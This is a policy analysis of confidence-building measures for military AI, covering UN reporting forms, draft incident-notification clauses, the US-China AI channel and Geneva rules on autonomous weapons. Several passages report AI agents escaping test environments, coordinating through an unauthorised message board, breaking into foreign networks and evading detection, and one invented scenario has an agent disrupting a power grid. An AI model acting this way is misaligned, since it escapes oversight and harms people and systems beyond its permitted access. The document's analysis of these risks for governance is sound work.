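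The register is more informative than its participation rate implies. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters have reported fairly consistently. Relying on these exporters makes the register vulnerable if even one of them leaves. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, withdrew in 2026, according to *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a page by the National Association for Gun Rights, an American lobby group that welcomed the move. If the United States stays out, nil reports from small states will not make up for the missing data. Reports on military AI would depend in the same way on the few countries with the most advanced programmes.

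Participation has been better for the biological declarations, which the parties agreed on in 1986 to reduce suspicion about one another's laboratories. The number filed each year has risen since 2017, and about 60 per cent of the parties filed one in 2024. An electronic portal and the option of keeping a declaration private may have helped, but it is hard to say how much either contributed.

Higher participation has not made the declarations very useful. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues point to doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. CBW Events adds that the declarations are widely agreed to lack the detail needed to judge whether a state is complying with the convention.

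A binding duty might produce more reports, though not from every state. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report every year on their arms imports and exports. Its secretariat put the reporting rate for the 2024 cycle at 68 per cent, ten months after the deadline. That is higher than the rate for any voluntary scheme in the table, but these states chose to join a treaty on the subject, so the legal duty may not explain the difference.

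### Common failures and how to design around them

States often fail to report for administrative reasons. The official who knew the password leaves, or nobody in the ministry thinks the form is their job. A clause can ask each state to name an office responsible for reporting, and let a state whose rules have not changed confirm its last report in one line. It can also require a public list of the states that have replied. The UN should update that list after the deadline to include late reports, which eventually raised the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting rate for 2021 from 62 to 72 per cent.

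A government may also fill in the form with copied text. In its 2025 reply, Chile, which has no nuclear weapons, called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear arms. The wording closely matches a pledge made by some nuclear powers. Shared phrases are harmless in a statement of views, but in a report on practice they would not show what a state does. The remedy is to ask for specific facts, such as the date of a policy, the office that carries out legal reviews, and what has changed since the last report.

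Small administrations already have too many forms to fill in. The UN secretariat itself produced 1,100 reports in a year, 20 per cent more than in 1990, and an internal review found that they are not widely read, according to Reuters' *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). A new form on military AI should therefore be short and accept documents that a state has already written.

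The Arms Trade Treaty offers a precedent for reusing material, since its members can tick a box to pass their annual report on to the UN register. The treaty's secretariat found that the share of reports passed on rose from 40 per cent for 2021 to 54 per cent for 2024. Only 8 per cent of the 2024 reports were made with the treaty's online reporting tool, so a drafter should not count on software to solve reporting problems.

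Training officials and letting states report in stages may help more. Officials from over 30 countries joined two days of online workshops on the arms register, according to UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting on* (2025). Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach to reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, in which a state first submits the forms it can complete and adds the others later.

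Selective disclosure is harder to prevent. A government can answer only the questions that make it look good, or keep the whole report private. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, studied private reports under the Arms Trade Treaty and found that they may result from a change of personnel or national policy. About 95 per cent of the states that had ever filed a private annual report had also reported publicly on their arms trade, either under the treaty or to the UN register. This suggests that many of them do not object to publication in principle.

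An AI form could make publication the default and let a state mark individual answers "withheld", so that readers can see where the gaps are. Some governments might prefer to file nothing. CBW Events raises a similar worry about the biological declarations, where asking for more information could reduce the number of returns. This is a reason to ask few questions. None of these remedies would show whether an answer is true, which would require verification.

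### An example clause and form

The following paragraphs are invented. They would ask for four reports from each state over six years.

> 1. *Calls upon* each Member State to send the Secretary-General, by 31 January 2028 and every two years after that until 2034, a report on its national rules for military AI, using the form annexed to this resolution;
>
> 2. *Affirms* that a State may answer "withheld" to any of questions 2 to 6, may confirm an earlier report instead of filing a new one, and need not disclose the identity, performance or operational use of any AI system;
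>
> 3. *Requests* the Secretary-General to publish each report within 30 days of receiving it and, by 31 March and 30 September of each reporting year, to publish a list of the States that have reported, confirmed an earlier report or not replied.

States would submit the form in January so that it isn't due near the arms register's 31 May deadline. The resolution would use the verb "calls upon" for the same reasons as with national contact points. The annexed form would fit on one page, with a one-line definition of military AI at the top. That definition can be broad because states report their rules and do not have to list their systems.

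| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Which office is responsible for policy on military AI? | Name, e-mail address, telephone number |
| 2. Does the State have a written policy on military AI? | Yes / no / withheld. If yes, title, date and a link or copy |
| 3. Must a legal review take place before the armed forces use a new weapon that contains AI? | Yes / no / withheld. If yes, the office in charge, and whether it repeats the review after a significant change |
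| 4. Does a written rule say which decisions on the use of force a human must take? | Yes / no / withheld. If yes, the rule or a summary of up to 150 words |
| 5. Must military AI systems pass tests before first use and after major updates? | Yes / no / withheld. If yes, the office that approves the results |
| 6. Must operators and commanders complete training before they use such systems? | Yes / no / withheld. If yes, the title of the course or standard |
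| 7. What has changed since the last report? | Nothing, or the numbers of the changed answers |
| 8. Does the State want help with any of these matters? | No, or the subject |

Nobody has measured how long this form takes to complete, so the hours below are rough assumptions. The small state has one defence ministry and few written rules. In the large state, six offices each spend a working day collecting answers.

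| Task | Small state (hours) | Large state (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right officials and reading the instructions | 3 | 8 |
| Collecting answers | 2 | 48 |
| Drafting and legal checks | 1 | 32 |
| Checking for secrets | 1 | 24 |
| Sign-off and filing | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 10 | 136 |

The first report would thus take a small state a little over one working day and a large state about 17 days. Confirming an unchanged report might take two hours in the small state and a week in the large one, where each office would have to check that nothing had changed. These estimates exclude writing a policy where none exists, which could take months and is the reason for question 8.

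For the largest military powers, the cost would be a smaller obstacle than their reluctance to discuss the subject at the UN. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and Russia both voted against the Assembly's second resolution on military AI in December 2025, although its main operative decision was to hold informal exchanges, scheduled for three days in Geneva. Either country could veto the clause above. To avoid a veto, a drafter might have to replace "calls upon" with "invites" and present the form as a suggested format. This would keep the questions and the public list but put less pressure on states to answer.

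## Incident notification, hotlines and other confidence-building measures

Periodic reports are too slow to help a minister who must decide within hours whether a power cut was an accident or an attack. States have faster confidence-building measures for that purpose, such as notices of accidents, hotlines, warnings before tests, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. These measures don't require any state to change its forces. They reduce the risk of escalation by letting a state give an innocent explanation, where one exists, before the other side assumes the worst and acts on it.

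### Why AI makes misreading likelier

Governments escalate by mistake when they see harm, suspect that a rival intended it, and think that waiting is dangerous. AI systems can act within seconds, which leaves less time to ask whether the harm was intended. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

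AI behaviour is also hard to explain, even for the system's developers. A government might truthfully tell a rival that it does not know why a model from one of its companies attacked a hospital network, and the rival would probably see this as an excuse. Intention is the hardest part to judge. An armoured column does not usually cross a border without orders, but an AI agent can break into a ministry's network without being told to, because doing so helps it finish a task, and the traces may look just like those of a skilled spy.

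The evidence for these measures is still thin. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Liao wants governments to work out such scenarios now, partly because China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

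### The break-ins of 2026

The 2026 break-ins show how such a misreading could start. In the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI agents left their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of the UN scientific panel's account. The agent that got into an Australian government site reached a database of health statistics.

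To the victims, each of these incidents looked like hacking. The consequences were mild partly because Hugging Face is a company and Australia is an American ally. The same agent inside a Chinese or Russian ministry could have caused a diplomatic crisis or worse.

The people who briefed the Council that September all wanted incident reporting, but they had different events in mind. Xinhua reported that Amodei asked for notification of incidents "significant to global security", which would exclude most of what happened in the summer. Altman wanted incidents classified as well as reported, and wanted operators of critical infrastructure to have access to the secure channels. Bengio warned that some AI systems have tried to evade detection and, if so, a developer may not know there is anything to report.

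### How a notification clause would work

The drafter first needs to define an AI incident. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published a definition in 2024 that covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. This definition works well for a research database but is far too broad a trigger for messages between governments, because it would include a biased hiring tool. The narrower wording suggested earlier, unauthorised access to a system in another state, would suit a Council text better if it also covered disruption.

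A notification system also needs a severity threshold, or contact points will receive too many minor notices to handle. The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report disease outbreaks, set a threshold without listing every disease. Officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread internationally, and must notify the World Health Organization if they answer yes to any two. An AI scale could be simpler, because the location and the type of system affected already indicate much about how serious an incident is.

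| Severity | What happened | Notice to other states |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | An AI system tried to leave its test environment and failed | None required |
| Foreign entry | It entered a system in another state but disrupted nothing important | In writing within 72 hours |
| Foreign disruption | It disrupted an essential service in another state, or entered a military or nuclear network there | By telephone within 2 hours, in writing within 24 |

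The first row leaves out near misses, which is a real drawback. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported his argument that transparency about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. But few governments would tell a rival about a failure it could not otherwise discover. Sharing anonymous summaries later among technical experts is a more realistic way to spread those lessons.

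The state where the developer or operator works should notify the state where the affected system is. This rule is hard to apply to a Franco-American company like Hugging Face. The United States would have had to notify France if the servers were in France, and perhaps nobody if they were in Virginia. The rule is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer does not know who is running them. The clause therefore has to cover both the state where the system was developed and the state from which it was operated, even if two governments sometimes report the same event.

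The state affected by an AI incident will often know about it before the state responsible does. A clause that only requires the responsible state to give notice would then not help in the most dangerous hours, so the affected state also needs a way to request information and a deadline for the reply. The International Health Regulations give states 24 hours to respond when the World Health Organization asks about an outbreak it has learned of from another source.

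Any deadline should run from when a government learns of the event. The Hugging Face break-in began on 9 July, so the 72-hour notice would have been due on 12 July if counted from the start, while the agents were still inside. But counting from when governments learn of an event gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Requiring companies to report to their own governments would partly address this, but would need separate clauses.

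The first message can be short, but it should cover when the event began, which network addresses the AI system used, whether it is still running, who operated it, and what access it may still have. An explanation of why it acted as it did can come later. Sharing full agent traces, as Delangue proposes, would give investigators much more information, but traces can be extremely long and may contain trade secrets, passwords and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. At first, the state need only make sure that the developer keeps them.

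The full notice should go only to the affected state, because details of how an AI agent got in would help the next attacker. The Secretary-General could receive the date, the two states' names and the severity, and publish these after allowing enough time for repairs.

No wording of a notification clause solves the problem of intelligence services, which deliberately break into foreign networks, increasingly with AI, and will not send notices about it. An explicit exemption would make the Council appear to approve of such operations, but if the clause covers them, states will silently breach it from the first day. The exemption suggested earlier for "information about military operations or capabilities" leaves it unclear whether intelligence operations are covered. That is probably the best available outcome, although it means that the absence of a notice proves nothing.

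An honest state should also not suffer for its honesty. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A drafter cannot prevent reactions like that, but can at least state that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. An invented text might read:

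The resolution could call upon each State to notify another State when it has reason to believe that an AI system developed on, or operated from, its territory has entered or disrupted an ICT system in that other State without authorisation. If the event has disrupted an essential service or reached a military or nuclear network, the notifying State would telephone the other State's contact point within 2 hours and send written notice within 24 hours. In other cases, it would send written notice within 72 hours. In all cases, it would send a fuller account within 30 days and ensure that the operator preserves its records until then. The resolution could also call upon each State that receives an enquiry about such an event to acknowledge it within 2 hours and reply within 24 hours with the information it has. It could affirm that a notice or reply is not an admission of legal responsibility,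 and request the Secretary-General to publish every six months a list of the notices, enquiries and replies that States have reported to the Secretariat, omitting technical details.

An unanswered enquiry would appear in the list, which gives paragraph 5 an outside check that paragraph 4 lacks.

### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have already agreed to some of these measures between themselves. The idea of a government dialogue on AI came out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to SCMP (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. In September, before Xi Jinping's return visit to Washington, officials discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan,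 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The outcome was more modest. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has only one sentence about the two countries' agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House version includes both measures but refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

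Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. China's summary names no office to answer calls and sets no deadline. It describes an intention to build a channel, and there is no public evidence yet of a working one.

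The follow-up meeting was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that the US and China would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but Washington had not published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News dated the dialogue itself to 27 November. On 24 November, the caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue took place.

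The choice of officials matters more than the missed or unreported date. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and United Daily News reported that preparations for the second did too. Finance and trade officials have the leaders' attention, but they do not run cyber defences. The arrangement also ties the channel to the trade relationship, and that November China was threatening countermeasures against new American limits on its access to technology.

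A separate military track may be more useful in a crisis. The Chinese and US armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). No public description of the memorandum links it to AI.

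The bilateral deal is useful for a Council text because it shows that both governments accept the principle of AI incident notices. It also shows the limits of what Washington would accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Paragraph 4 above should avoid that objection, since states would send notices directly to each other. Washington is more likely to object to paragraph 6 because of its UN list.

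### What earlier agreements achieved

#### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It prohibited, among other things, simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. It also required the two sides to give several days' warning of dangerous activities at sea, report collisions through naval attachés, and hold annual meetings between the navies to go over what had gone wrong.

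Sean Lynn-Jones, writing in *International Security* in 1985, called the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement a quiet success for arms control. The two navies kept up their meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. Relations between the superpowers had also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement does not deserve all the credit for preventing naval incidents.

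The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked because neither navy wanted a collision and each captain could see whether the other was following the rules. AI companies and their governments have a similar interest in avoiding accidents, but they cannot watch an AI agent the way a captain could watch another ship. In practice, the agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, the most secret vessels, and governments would probably exclude their most sensitive AI systems from a similar agreement.

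China and the United States have their own version, a set of rules from 2014 for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times reported that the two militaries reviewed how they had applied these rules at talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Beijing had cancelled the same series of talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so this channel can be unavailable when tensions are high.

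A government may refuse to use a hotline in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. The United States and Russia have done somewhat better. In 2013 they agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to send a warning about interference in the American election. The message got through, but warning a suspected attacker is different from explaining an accident.

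#### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The closest legal model for AI incident notification is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention that September.

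The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must notify those who may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then supply details such as the assumed cause and the likely course of the release. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. All of these provisions would transfer quite well to AI, including voluntary reporting for weapons, although "forthwith" gives a reluctant government more room to delay than a deadline in hours would.

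The convention's limits became visible in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and German scientists traced its probable origin to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no state has accepted responsibility. A government could more easily stay silent about an incident involving an AI agent if only the victim held evidence of it.

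#### The UN directory of cyber contacts

The least demanding precedent is the voluntary UN directory of cyber contact points, which has 121 members. States agreed on it in 2023, and UNODA opened it in May 2024. Each member can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and UNODA regularly sends test messages to see who replies.

There is much more public information about the directory's membership and tests than about its use. The governments concerned exchange messages about real incidents among themselves, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directory has ever calmed a dispute. It is still the obvious place to list the AI contact points suggested earlier. A government could add one to its existing entry in a few minutes, but would need longer to find an official who knows whom to call at the country's AI companies.

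### Other candidates

Researchers have suggested many more measures. In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists miscalculation and escalation among the dangers that such measures should address. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, collects ideas from a workshop, including hotlines, incident sharing and joint exercises. Most of these proposals draw on analogies with older weapons, some of which fit AI better than others.

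In an exchange of doctrine, officers from rival states explain when their forces would rely on AI and what they would treat as an attack. Knowing what a rival would treat as an attack is more valuable. If a state knows that its rival regards any intrusion into early-warning systems as preparation for war, it can order its own operators to stay away from them. When these exchanges fail, it is usually because officers give prepared speeches about responsible use. A mandate that sets a question, such as "How would your forces respond to an intrusion of unknown origin?", might produce more useful answers.

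**Notice of tests.** Many states notify each other before launching a ballistic missile, because radars and satellites will detect the launch and someone might mistake it for an attack. Other states can't see most AI tests, so giving notice would reveal a secret without preventing a misunderstanding. The case for notice is much stronger when other states can see the test, such as a large drone swarm near a border, or when the system being tested could escape onto the internet. The Vienna Document, a long-standing agreement among European states, requires 42 days' notice of large military exercises. It exempts exercises held without warning to the troops involved. Russia used that exemption heavily, so an AI clause should leave it out.

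**Joint exercises.** Officials from several states could spend a day working through an invented incident, using their real contact lists. Such exercises cost little, require states to disclose little, and would supply some of the scenarios that Liao found missing. They also expose problems that documents don't show, such as a contact point who needs a minister's permission to speak. The Council could invite the Secretary-General to run one each year and report how many states took part and how quickly they answered.

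**Conduct of uncrewed vehicles.** Horowitz and Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Two incidents illustrate the practical need for one. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea and returned it five days later, and in 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. Nobody was hurt in either incident, possibly because the vehicles had no crew. The absence of a crew can also tempt commanders to take risks they would not take with a crewed ship.

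The older rules were written for ships with a captain who can read a signal and decide to turn away. New rules could require an uncrewed vessel to show that it has no crew, keep a minimum distance from foreign warships, and have an operator who answers on a common radio frequency. Other navies could observe a breach directly, which is rarely possible with measures on AI. Drafters would still have to specify what the vessel should do when it loses contact with its operator. The Council is poorly suited to setting exact distances, but it could call on states that already have encounter rules to extend them to uncrewed vehicles by a set date.

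### A power cut, hour by hour

Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and gets into the control system of a power grid in state B. The two governments distrust each other. The times below are invented, but the steps are plausible.

| Hour | Without the measure | With paragraphs 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent disconnects several substations. Two million people in B lose power. | The same. |
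| 1 | B's engineers find the intruder and trace it to a data centre in A. | The same. B's contact point telephones A's. |
| 2 | B puts its forces on alert. Its ambassador in A can reach nobody who knows anything. | B puts its forces on alert. A's contact point has acknowledged the call, says that it has no information yet, and starts ringing A's AI companies. |
| 4 | The company notices that its agent is missing and shuts it down. It consults its lawyers. | The company shuts the agent down and tells A's government. |
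| 5 | The intrusion stops. B cannot tell whether the attacker has finished or is preparing a second strike. | A telephones B to say that a company test went wrong. It gives the shutdown time, the addresses used and the access the agent still had. |
| 9 | B breaks into A's power grid so that it can retaliate quickly. | B's engineers confirm the details and close the remaining ways in. |
| 14 | A discovers B's intrusion. Knowing nothing of the first one, it concludes that B is about to attack. | B has restored most of the power. Its forces stay on alert. |
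| 24 | Each government has real evidence that the other attacked its grid. | A sends its written notice. B demands compensation. |

The measure changes what happens between hours 5 and 14, when B would otherwise have acted on the reasonable belief that a second strike was coming. It does not help the two million people in the first few hours or make B friendly. It would have failed if the company had waited for its lawyers, or if A's contact point had not answered the telephone.

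B also has to decide whether to believe A, since a government that had attacked on purpose could tell the same story. Matching times and addresses show only that A knows what the agent did, which would also be true if A had attacked deliberately. The list of remaining access is better evidence, because a state planning a second strike would be giving up the means to carry it out. B cannot be sure that the list is complete, but its engineers can test every entry that night.

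## Rules for the military use of AI

Rules on military use would limit how armed forces may use AI, which hotlines and incident notices do not. They could, for example, reserve certain decisions for people or require tests before a system goes into service. Governments have already accepted wording for almost all of these rules, but often because each could interpret it in its own way. A resolution that reused this wording would leave their disagreements unresolved.

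### Where the wording comes from

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It is a non-binding list of practices for national armed forces, including legal reviews, training, testing and a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

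The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in the same month.

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
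| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

American policy changed between the second and third summits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that a January 2026 Pentagon memo set out a strategy for adopting AI faster. The 2026 principles were also more specific, which may have put off some other governments.

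The General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI, 79/239 and 80/58, give armed forces no detailed instructions. Bruun and colleagues write that the informal exchanges arranged under 80/58 were to be open to industry, researchers and civil society as well as governments. A separate Assembly resolution of December 2025 deals with AI in nuclear command and control.

The most detailed text is a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the group of governmental experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The convention dates from 1980 and has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

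The parties then met in November to decide what to do with these elements. Most wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The decision of 21 November gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

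The Geneva elements have the backing of all the major military powers, which no REAIM text since 2023 has had. But they are not yet rules. According to a transcript published by the UN, Türkiye stated for the record before the experts adopted them that they create no new legal obligations and should not serve as a step towards a treaty.

### International humanitarian law applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. General Assembly resolution 79/239 affirms that this law, the UN Charter and human rights law apply to military AI. The Council could affirm the same in one sentence.

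These duties already bind armies, so formally an army would not have to change anything. In practice, it should be able to show who carries out each check when software does part of the work. If a program flags a building as a command post because of the phone traffic around it, for example, someone still has to estimate how many civilians are inside and judge whether destroying it is worth the harm to them. The answers depend on the circumstances, and UNODA (2026) lists four workshops at the September session where delegates could practise on invented battlefield scenarios.

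Governments disagree about which law the rules should mention. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the September meetings, records Panama and Bangladesh asking for the paragraph under discussion to refer to international law in general, which would include human rights law. Israel wanted it to refer only to humanitarian law, so that it would not add obligations from other bodies of law. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later summarised the adopted elements with the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which leaves open whether human rights law is included.

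That phrase would be too narrow for the Council, which also has to deal with force used outside war, such as an armed drone firing across a border in peacetime. The Assembly's broader wording is the better model.

States can also use an affirmation of existing law to argue against further rules. In the September preparations for the review conference, Russia said that international law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A drafter who wants to leave room for further rules should add that the affirmation is "without prejudice to further measures".

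### Human judgement over the use of force

Almost every government agrees that people should have some role in decisions to use force, but governments have argued for years over what to call that role.

| Phrase | Origin | What its supporters usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and some states in Geneva | People understand the system and can limit what it does |
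| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A US Defense Department directive of 2012 | People exercise judgement, but how much and when depends on the weapon and the situation |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Drafts of the Geneva text | People need both, to a degree that varies with the circumstances |
| "Control and human judgment" | The Geneva elements of September 2026 | Governments disagree |

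The last change moves the word "human" away from "control", and Britain, Israel and Greece could all support the new order for different reasons. Britain supported it because, in its view, human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force relies on. Israel had objected that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. Greece, by contrast, accepted the new order on the grounds that it made clear that humans exercise the control.

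The practical dispute is over whether people must still be able to intervene after activating a weapon. Ireland proposed that they remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, argued that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An air-defence crew could meet this standard without approving each shot by deciding beforehand that the system may fire for one hour, in airspace closed to airliners, at objects that move like missiles.

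Under this approach, commanders would assess a weapon's likely effects before activating it and set limits on its targets, area and duration. There is still disagreement about how firm those limits must be. The ICRC regarded the measures in the September draft as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not accept that they were cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional.

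None of this wording covers AI that only recommends targets, because a person formally decides whether to attack. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds approving each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is accurate, a rule that only required human approval would have allowed this practice.

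A Council resolution on military AI should describe what a person needs to make a real decision about an attack. It could call upon states to ensure that whoever approves an attack has "the time, information and authority to reject" an AI system's recommendation. Armies would then have to show their officers the evidence behind each recommendation and stop setting approval quotas that leave no time to read it. They would also attack fewer targets per day, so some defence ministries would resist.

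### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are not, although the United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The Political Declaration avoids relying on the protocol by recommending "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews".

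Under this rule, an army without a review procedure would have to find lawyers and engineers who can work together and give them the power to delay a purchase. The main change for an army that already has a procedure would be having to review the same weapon repeatedly, because a software update can change which objects a drone attacks, whereas a rifle that passed its review in 2010 has not changed since.

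At the September session, Pakistan welcomed a draft provision that extended legal reviews to modifications affecting how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph of the same provision, arguing that the idea of a legal review already covered it, according to the UN's transcript. Türkiye later insisted that each state would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, which may mean that a state outside the protocol has no duty to conduct them.

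Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers can argue that this covers a program that ranks targets, but a ministry could decide that the program needs no review because it does not fire a weapon, even if commanders follow its rankings almost every time. The Council could settle the point by asking states to review "weapons and AI systems that inform decisions to use force". It should also ask them to repeat the review after any change that may materially alter a system's effects.

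### Testing before deployment

Under the Political Declaration, states should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout its life cycle. Armed forces would first have to write down what each system is for. A drone tested against tanks in open country would need more tests before its operators sent it into a city or into snow. Under the declaration, states should also have safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that ability needs testing too.

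A requirement for "rigorous" testing does not define what a system must achieve to pass. Governments have also found it hard to agree on where testing may take place. In den Bosch explained that the Geneva drafts had moved towards simulations so that battlefields would not become testing grounds, but delegations then asked what made a simulation realistic. Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", a phrase that could arguably allow testing on the battlefield again.

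States disagreed more deeply about whether a weapon must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan made the clearest case for these requirements. It argued that a commander can judge an attack in advance only if the system behaves predictably and consistently, and that investigators can later establish responsibility only if they can trace what the system did and explain why. Russia replied that the terms were unclear and that it could not accept them without definitions.

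Russia had a point about explainability in particular. Engineers often cannot fully explain why a neural network produced a given output, so a strict requirement might rule out much of the AI that armies already use, while a loose one might accept any plausible explanation, even if it is wrong.

According to the chair's summary, the elements the experts settled on require only that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". An earlier draft would have required states to ensure an understanding of both, which the chair considered difficult to achieve.

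The Council could avoid much of this dispute by asking states for evidence of testing rather than for software with particular qualities. It might call upon states to test a system in conditions that resemble its intended use, record the results and have an official outside the development team approve them. In wartime, an army that updates its drones every week to defeat enemy jamming will not wait a month for approval, and states would probably ignore a text that didn't allow for this. A rule that called for a shorter test after minor updates, followed by a full one within a set period, would be easier to follow.

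### Limits on autonomous weapon systems

Many governments favour prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restricting the rest. The ICRC (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for all others.

The Geneva elements do not go as far. They describe the weapons they cover and set out what humanitarian law prohibits and requires when armies use them. In the meeting just before the text's adoption, In den Bosch recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. An army therefore could not exclude a drone from the description by calling it a surveillance aircraft with an optional attack mode.

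His explanation also helps distinguish these weapons from ordinary guided ones. If officers choose an enemy formation and fire a missile that selects among its vehicles, people have chosen the group of targets. If they instead set the missile to search for any vehicle of a certain type, the system determines which objects to attack, so the description covers it.

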